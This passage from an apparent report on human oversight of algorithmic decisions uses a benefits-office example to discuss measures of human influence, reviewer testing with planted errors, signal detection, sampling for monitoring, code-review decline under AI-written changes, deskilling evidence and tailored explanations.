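The difference between H(Z) and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that the flag removes. Dividing that difference by H(Z) gives the share of the uncertainty that the flag accounts for, and the rest is the human share:

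human share = 1 − [H(Z) − H(Z|Y)] / H(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

This is 0 if the flag completely determines the result and 1 if the result does not depend on the flag at all.

The careful reviewer described earlier stops 300 of the 500 flagged payments. The other 9,500 payments always go out, so they add no uncertainty once the flag is known. Among the flagged claims, p is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.971 bits. Flagged claims make up 5% of the total, so H(Z|Y) is 0.05 × 0.971, or 0.0485 bits. Across all 10,000 claims, 3% of payments stop, so H(Z) is 0.194 bits. The human share is 0.0485 / 0.194, or about 25%.

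| Reviewer | Payments stopped | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Uncertainty once the flag is known (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 300 | 0.194 | 0.0485 | 25% |
| Passive | 483 | 0.279 | 0.0107 | 4% |
| Tosses a coin | 250 | 0.169 | 0.0500 | 30% |
| Never makes a mistake | 200 | 0.141 | 0.0485 | 34% |

The calculation has to cover all 10,000 claims. If it covered only the 500 flagged ones, Y would always be 1, so knowing Y would remove no uncertainty. Even the passive reviewer, who confirms nearly everything, would then have a share of 100%.

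The coin-tosser loses the office 7,500 euros a month, yet has a larger share than the careful reviewer. The share measures how much a reviewer influences the results, regardless of whether her decisions are right. A reviewer who stopped 200 valid claims and let every wrong one through would have the same 34% share as one who never made a mistake. A very low share is more informative because it means the reviewer hardly affects the results, though that may be reasonable if the model is excellent.

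An office could also overestimate the reviewer's share by leaving out some of the model's output. Suppose a reviewer dismisses every flag with a score below 80 and stops the other 220 payments. If the office leaves out the scores, her share appears to be 32%. Her true share is zero, because anyone who knew the scores could predict all her decisions. Douer and Meyer's general formula avoids this mistake by conditioning on all the information and analysis that the automation produces, as well as its final classification.

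### When the model is much better than the person

Douer and Meyer used the measure to model a weapon system in which a machine and an operator each try to distinguish targets from objects that resemble them. Each one's sensitivity is how well it can tell the two apart. Although the operator always had the final say, the human share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and was close to zero once the machine was more than three times as sensitive.

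The result assumes that one object in five was a target, that the operator and the machine used the same weights for the benefits of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones, and that the operator was perfectly rational and knew exactly how good the machine was. Real people who perform worse than a machine sometimes rely on it less than they should, which gives them more influence than the model predicts and makes outcomes worse.

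Varying the numbers did not change the general pattern as long as the operator and the machine used the same weights for errors and the same estimate of how common targets were. Differences between them could matter a lot. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share was below 10% if the two used similar criteria for calling something a target, but between 40% and 50% if their criteria differed by a factor of more than ten. A benefits reviewer who thinks that stopping a valid payment is far worse than the threshold implies could therefore keep considerable influence over decisions even when the model is much better than she is. Whether she should depends on whether she or the manager has weighed the two kinds of error correctly.

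The model gives the same human share whether the operator must approve each action or may only veto it, because a rational operator would make the same choices either way. It leaves out the main danger of the 48-hour rule, which is that nobody may read some of the files in time.

A person's share of causal responsibility can also change during a shift. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) extended this line of work to decisions that unfold over time. They describe a "Responsibility Cliff", where a person's causal responsibility changes because fatigue or something else weakens her ability to detect problems.

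*Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) applied the measure to a common fault in the control room of a dairy factory. The automation judged the fault so much better than the operator that the operator's best policy was to follow it. The operator's calculated share of responsibility was therefore zero, but managers and other outside observers assigned the operator much more. Some of them may have been thinking of the operator's duties instead of causal influence. Even so, managers who judge this way might blame an operator who was right to trust the machine.

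### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people had a lot of influence over decisions but still did not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who did sums against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much money to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

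In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third decided alone, a third with advice from a fair model, and a third with advice from a generic one. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

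The professionals did not follow the advice closely. Even when the model's overall grades for two applicants differed by 2, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendations.

The models still changed who was chosen. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the bias in favour of women but did not reduce the bias in favour of Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one.

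If a model recommends each option in a pair equally often, a person who follows it 55% of the time has a human share of about 99% on Douer and Meyer's measure, which would suggest almost complete independence. Even that slight influence can change how a group fares if it favors the same side over thousands of choices. The professionals' disagreements with the generic model did not cancel its bias, probably because they were not directed at that bias.

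The experiment is a limited test of review in a real office because the professionals saw the same few characteristics as the generic model and could not phone an applicant or ask for a document. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override a model and whether their past decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

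### The case against relying on oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Policies that depend on it can therefore cause harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies shift responsibility to junior staff.

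Washington State allows government agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". If reviewers cannot recognise a mistaken match, agencies can meet this condition without making their use of the technology safer.

Green would still let governments use algorithms and human reviewers, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. Some algorithms would fail at this stage because they violate basic rights or do not suit the decision, and human review cannot fix either problem.

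Sterz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from mixed evidence. They cite studies in which operators did catch a system's mistakes, and they describe several ways to make this more likely. Training can show reviewers the system's errors before they encounter them at work. Reviewers can also form their own view before seeing the model's output, so that a high score does not lead them to notice only the facts that support it. However, people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first.

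Another approach sends people only the cases where they can help. In conformal prediction, the model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the answer if the set has only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

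Better design can also improve the reviewer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on ideas from workshops and research on work design to recommend interfaces that help people see their contribution as meaningful. This may strengthen their intention to do the job well, but designers can do little about a reviewer with a conflicting interest.

These replies show that review can work, which is a good reason to keep it. But they do not provide the evidence Green demands, since Sterz and colleagues accept that training and similar measures have had inconsistent results. An office that adopts such a measure still has to find out whether it works for its own staff and claims. It can test this before the model affects anybody by having reviewers judge old claims whose correct outcome the office has already established.

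### How staff targets can remove discretion

Good training and a clear display will not help much if an employer punishes people for disagreeing with the algorithm. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described such pressure at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in its database and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers gathered the patient's records and could recommend a longer stay. A physician employed as a medical reviewer then decided whether the insurer would keep paying.

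Internal documents showed that in 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it reduced this to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for no more than 101. A manager who obtained ten extra days for one patient would have to get the others out a total of nine days early.

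Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she attributed to her caseload. UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so. It also said that medical directors make the decisions based on Medicare's criteria, and that the target is one of several performance measures and does not apply to individual patients.

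If the former employees' accounts are accurate, nobody met all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The case managers knew the patients but had a personal reason not to recommend the care they thought necessary. The physicians had the power to approve that care, but a supervisor told staff that one of them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

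If a similar target in the benefits office let the reviewer dismiss no more than 1% of the flags, she could dismiss only five a month, even though her "dismiss" button would still work. At least 295 of the 300 valid claims that the model flags would then lose their payments, and her share on Douer and Meyer's measure would be about 1.4%.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the 1% target and the threat of discipline to limit employees' discretion. The insurer had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract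 and breach of the duty of good faith continue because the court could resolve them by examining the insurance documents.

UnitedHealth disputes that it used nH Predict to decide coverage. The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires it to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care. It must also produce documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the algorithm, but not the source code. An outsider may learn more about whether people really made the decisions from these personnel records than from the code.

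The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the case moved over the summer toward a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action.

HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may well have had stronger cases than the rest, so the 90% figure does not show how often the algorithm was wrong.

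### A test the office could run

The benefits office can test its reviewer by planting errors, having a second person review cases blind, and tracking how often she overrides the algorithm and how long she spends on each case. It should tell her that it runs these tests, but not which files they include.

The office plants errors by adding invented claims with known answers to her normal queue. Some are flagged by mistake and others correctly, and none can affect a real payment. The office can then compare the share of mistaken flags she dismisses with the share of correct flags she dismisses, and check whether the gap is larger than 6.25 percentage points, where she breaks even.

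| Reviewer | Override rate | Mistaken flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Passive | 3.4% | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Dismisses all scores below 80 | 56% | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

If testers planted 100 files of each kind over several months, the careful reviewer's difference of 50 points would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is easily enough to distinguish her from someone who decides by tossing a coin. They would need more than 400 files of each kind to show that the passive reviewer's difference is below 6.25 points.

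The reviewer who dismisses every flag that scores below 80 does well on this test by reading only the score. The office could get the same result more cheaply by raising the threshold. To detect her, it should plant mistaken flags with high scores as well as low ones, because she would miss every error with a score above 80. It should also vary how hard the errors are to find. An outdated tax record may be visible on the screen, but a reviewer may find a mistake in an employer's letter only by phoning the employer.

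Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of, so a blind second review uses real claims. Another caseworker judges a random sample of them without seeing the score, the flag or the first decision. The sample must include some unflagged claims, or the second caseworker will know that the model flagged every file. When the two caseworkers disagree, the office investigates the claim fully. It should also investigate a few claims on which they agree, since both may have relied on the same wrong record.

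An override rate is the share of the algorithm's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is a poor measure of quality by itself, as the coin-tosser shows. It is more useful for noticing differences, such as when one reviewer almost never dismisses flags on seasonal workers, or when the rate halves after a new manager arrives. The office should also trace some dismissed flags through to the bank to check that the claimants received their money. It should not set a target for the rate, because staff would have a reason to meet it regardless of what the files contained.

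Time per case can show that a review was impossible. If one person works 140 hours a month and has 500 flags to review, she has less than 17 minutes for each, including phone calls. If she confirms a flag in less time than it takes to open the tax record and the employer's letter, she cannot have read them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that plaintiffs in a lawsuit against another American insurer, Cigna, allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. A long review proves much less, since the reviewer may have been waiting on the phone or doing something else.

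The results should help the office decide what to change. If the reviewer catches outdated records only when the screen shows their dates, the office should put the date on every screen. If she notes the problem in writing but still confirms the flag, the office should look at her targets and ask what would have happened to her if she had dismissed the flag.

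## Keeping monitoring effective as volume grows

The benefits office can use planted errors and blind reviews to measure how well its reviewer works this month, but a good result may not last. If the model improves, its mistakes become rarer and she has less reason to look for them. If the office takes on more claims, she has less time for each one. The office therefore needs some monitoring that does not depend on one person reading every file closely.

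### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and the operator needs them just when something unusual has gone wrong. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its working as it goes and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in,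 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Researchers now call part of this problem complacency, which means checking a system less than one should because it usually works. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

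People can also rely too much on the absence of a flag. In another experiment Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is in a clinic, because the researchers included far more errors than a system in use would make. Doctors might be more careful when the stakes are real but less careful when errors are rarer. The benefits office has a similar risk with the 9,500 claims its model does not flag, since a caseworker who opens one for another reason may assume it is fine.

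Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Many studies, including *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, have examined the "vigilance decrement", the decline in how often people detect infrequent signals as a task goes on. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets make up less of what they see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in people who labelled items for AI systems. In one of its experiments, participants missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduces errors, but it did not reduce those misses. For example, if three reviewers each independently miss 55% of errors, a majority vote among them will miss 57%.

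Seeing the system fail may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, planted errors could help keep the benefits reviewer alert as well as test her, as long as she sees them often. Asking her how sure she feels would be less useful, since participants were often highly confident after missing a defect.

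### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who almost never dismisses a flag may be unable to recognise mistakes, or may recognise them but hesitate to act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a way to separate these two problems. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error once she sees some evidence of it.

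In the simplest version of the theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how doubtful the flag is. These impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct flags and one, further to the right, for mistaken flags. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the point beyond which she dismisses a flag, measured from midway between the peaks. If H is the share of mistaken flags she dismisses, F is the share of correct flags she dismisses, and z converts a share into standard deviations, then

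d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that she is reluctant to dismiss flags.

| Reviewer | Mistaken flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Passive | 5% | 1% | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Passive, if she moved her criterion to the midpoint | 63% | 37% | 0.68 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

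The passive reviewer is worse than the careful one at recognising mistakes, and she is also far more reluctant to dismiss a flag. If she moved her criterion to the midpoint but was no better at telling correct flags from mistaken ones, she would save the office about 24,500 euros a month instead of losing it 2,700. Training, or a screen that shows the date of the tax record, could raise her sensitivity, while removing a target that penalises dismissals would change her criterion. The office should be cautious about one month's figures, however, because she dismissed only two correct flags. If she had dismissed four, her estimated d′ would be 0.41.

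The best criterion depends on how common mistaken flags are. Suppose the model improves until only 10 of its 500 flags are mistaken. If the careful reviewer kept dismissing 60% of mistaken flags and 10% of correct ones, she would save six valid claims and let 49 wrong payments through. At the costs used earlier (400 euros for a false stop and 600 for a miss), her reviews would lose the office 27,000 euros a month, not counting her pay. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns more generally that reviewers can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate.

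She should therefore become much more reluctant to dismiss flags, so what looks like complacency may partly be a sensible response to a better model. At the best criterion for her sensitivity, she would catch only about 2% of the mistaken flags, so reading every flag is no longer a good use of her time unless she can add information that makes mistakes much easier to recognise.

Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which first requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the model flags 10% of valid claims from seasonal workers and 3% of valid claims from everyone else. This is unfair if everyone with a valid claim should face the same risk of being flagged, but it may be fair if the standard is that flags should be correct equally often in both groups. The reviewer cannot apply either standard to a single file, because both concern rates across many files.

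### What each layer of oversight can see

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone checks individual outputs and can change them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone studies many cases over days or weeks and can retrain the system, redesign it or change the work around it. In the compliance layer, someone checks whether the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual duties and can enforce them.

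| Layer | In the benefits office | Errors it can see | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | The reviewer reads a flagged file | An outdated tax record in that file | Wrong payments the model did not flag; differences between groups |
| Systemic | An analyst studies a month of decisions | Too many mistaken flags on seasonal workers; a fall in accuracy after a rule change | Isolated mistakes; anything the office does not measure |
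| Compliance | An officer compares the office's practice with the law | Payments stopped without legal authority, notice or a way to appeal | Decisions that follow the procedure but are wrong |

A system can fail badly without the people in the real-time layer noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time. They might have noticed that many were false, but when the model missed a case, they had no alert to question.

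The systemic layer misses problems that nobody measures. Sánchez also describes an audit of a program that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it chose too few Black patients. The auditors estimated that a direct measure of illness would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A team that monitored only how well the program predicted costs would have found nothing wrong.

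The layers work best if the people in them share information across layers. When the reviewer finds a third outdated tax record in a week, she can tell an analyst, who can check whether other seasonal workers are affected and have the system changed. Gaube and colleagues note that the layers are roles, so one person may fill several. Adding people does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility because it was shared.

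Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring at every layer requires that information about a problem is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Even a reviewer who sees the date of the tax record may not know that a three-month delay matters for someone with a seasonal wage. The error remains if any of these steps fails, so it is worth finding out which one failed before buying a new dashboard or training staff.

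### How many cases to sample

An office can monitor a system without reading every case by checking a random sample. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the probability that n random cases include at least one affected case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the office needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when the fault is rare. If reviewers recognise the fault only some of the time, p should be multiplied by the probability that they do.

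| Share of cases with the fault | Chance that a reviewer recognises it | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 100% | about 300,000 |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so an office with a million claims a month needs the same 299 cases to find a 1% fault as an office with 10,000. For reasonably common faults, this is a strong reply to the argument that people must lose control once there are too many decisions to watch. It does not work for a very rare fault that does severe harm, because the sample would have to be enormous.

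Sampling also takes time. If a new fault affects 1% of claims, an office that checks ten random claims a day needs about a month to have a 95% chance of sampling an affected one. In that time, the fault affects about 100 people if the office handles 10,000 claims a month, and 10,000 people if it handles a million. A larger office should therefore check more claims per day to find faults sooner.

Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. The 100 wrongly paid claims that the model misses are among the 9,500 that nobody reviews, so a reviewer who judged every flag perfectly would still miss them. A random sample of 300 unflagged claims has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If staff recognise only half of the wrong payments they see, the chance of recognising at least one falls to about 79%.

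Finding a missed claim shows that there is a problem but reveals little about its size. If the office found three in a sample of 300, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 275 a month. After a year of such monthly samples, it would have checked 3,600 claims and probably found about 38 missed ones. It could then estimate the number at roughly 70 to 140 a month, if the rate had stayed the same.

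*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. It compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with a combination of flagged cases and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with AI-only review and 25 with the combination. Even when it flagged all of those errors, 21 reached the target with AI-only review and 27 with the combination. Only ordinary review could find the types of error that the AI could not detect.

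The office can find a fault with far fewer checks if it already suspects where the fault lies. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims come from seasonal workers and that an outdated record affects half of them, or 1% of all claims. A random sample of all claims would need 299 files to have a 95% chance of including an affected claim. Five random files from seasonal workers would have a 97% chance. The office still needs the general sample to find problems that nobody suspects.

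### When there are more cases than reviewers can read

Software companies have recently faced a sudden rise in work that needs review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes and the company had reached its target. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

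People reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and less thoroughly. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Even so, developers did not later revert (undo) a larger share of changes. This is evidence that quality did not collapse, since many badly broken changes would probably have led to more reverts. It is much weaker evidence that the lost reviews had been unnecessary, because a change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues point out that the revert rate misses defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.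 They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was added, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. But they could not tell whether any particular fix repaired the earlier change.

The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may have had a different experience. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in comments across 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes that used AI as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes that did not. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved, or that reviewers had less time for everything, including code written by people.

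The benefits office should ask who would notice each kind of error before it treats a steady figure as reassuring. If its careful reviewer became passive, the office would stop 285 valid claims a month instead of 120. If a third of those claimants appealed and won, successful appeals would rise from 40 to 95, giving the office a clear warning. Nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so a rise in missed invalid claims would produce no warning.

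Suppose the number of claims tripled and the office increased its review staff from one full-time post to one and a half. Each full-time reviewer would have 1,000 flags a month and about eight minutes for each, half the time available now. The office could raise the threshold from 70 to 80, which would cut the flags per reviewer to 440 a month and allow 19 minutes for each.

At the original volume, the monthly cost with the careful reviewer is 127,500 euros at either threshold, if she is equally accurate at both. The higher threshold, 80, requires her to read 220 files instead of 500. It also stops 84 fewer valid claims and lets through 63 more wrong payments, so managers should make this choice openly and not leave it to an overworked reviewer. He et al. similarly advise software companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance what can go through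 without human review, and track what people have stopped reviewing.

Offices can also direct their checks to where they will learn the most. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider an organisation that uses AI predictions to estimate averages for many tasks and can afford only a limited number of human checks to correct them. If it knew how hard each task was, it would give each one a number of checks proportional to

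√(importance × difficulty / cost per check)

Difficulty here means how much the human answers still vary after accounting for the AI's predictions. If two tasks are equally important and cost the same to check, but one is four times as difficult, the harder one should get twice as many checks. The organisation does not know the difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it from the checks as they come in. It assigns the next check to the task where one more could plausibly reduce the error most, with some allowance for tasks whose difficulty is still uncertain.

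In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as spreading checks evenly while using up to 22.7% fewer checks. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The benefits office could use a similar method to estimate error rates for different types of benefit, but not to identify which individual files are wrong. The modest saving on real data suggests that a small office could start by spreading its checks evenly.

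### Whether people lose their skills

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills now arises with AI in medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

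This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences. Detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

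A later trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
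|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The trial could have missed a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. They also had nearly two years to improve with practice, which could have hidden some loss.

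The two studies do not necessarily conflict. When researchers measured the doctors' work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people no longer have the tool. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

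There is some evidence that people may do worse without a tool while they are still used to having it, but little evidence so far of a lasting loss of skill. Neither trial provides much evidence about people who never learned to work without AI, since even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started. A benefits reviewer who has only ever judged flagged claims with the score in front of her may never have learned to judge them without it. The office can give her some practice by mixing its monthly sample of 300 unflagged claims with flagged ones and having her judge them all without seeing the scores. At 15 euros a review, the 300 claims would cost 4,500 euros a month, but the office needs to check them anyway to find out what the model is missing.

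## Getting explanations that people can act on

Judging some claims without the scores keeps a reviewer in practice, but she usually has a score and must decide whether it is misleading. She cannot tell from the number 73 alone, so she needs to know what produced it. The auditors who check the office's work and the farm worker who loses her money also need to know, but for other purposes.

### One decision explained to three people

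Suppose that in June the reviewer confirms the farm worker's flag and the payment stops. The reviewer had to spot a wrong output before it took effect, so her screen should have pointed her to something she could check:

> The score is 73, and the threshold is 70. The income declared for June differs from the tax record, which covers March. If the two matched, the score would be 8. The address has changed twice this year. No one has checked the employer's letter yet.

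An auditor is looking for a pattern and needs to see the payment among similar ones:

> In June the model flagged 20 of about 200 valid claims from seasonal workers (10%) and 280 of about 9,500 other valid claims (3%). This claim is one of the 20. In 18 of those 20 claims, the incomes differed only because the tax record was out of date. The reviewer dismissed 12 of the 20 flags and confirmed 8.

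The farm worker must be able to contest the result:

> We stopped your June payment because the income you declared differs from your tax record for March. A computer program compared the two. It also counted your two changes of address this year, which made a check more likely. A member of staff then confirmed the decision. If your income has changed since March, you can send us a payslip or a letter from your employer and we will look at your claim again. You can also appeal.

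The farm worker could not tell what to send from the auditor's percentages. An auditor who read only letters like hers would not see that the model flags seasonal workers with valid claims three times as often as other people with valid claims.

The most useful fact in all three is the date of the tax record. No technique for explaining the model would reveal it, because the date is not one of the model's two inputs. The office has to add the date from its own files.

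### What the main methods leave out

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes transparent models, whose workings a person can follow, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces after the model gives its output.

The office's formula is a transparent model. With 200 features instead of two, it would still be the same kind of sum, but few people could follow it. Even a short formula doesn't show where its weights came from, such as the inspectors' past choices about which files to open.

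For a model that nobody can read, analysts often estimate how much each input influenced the score. LIME, one of the techniques that Lima and colleagues mention, fits a simple model to the complicated model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question. Another common technique uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. With two inputs, this takes four calculations:

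| Changes of address | Income differs from tax record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.8 |
| 2 | No | 8.3 |
| 0 | Yes | 35.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 73.1 |

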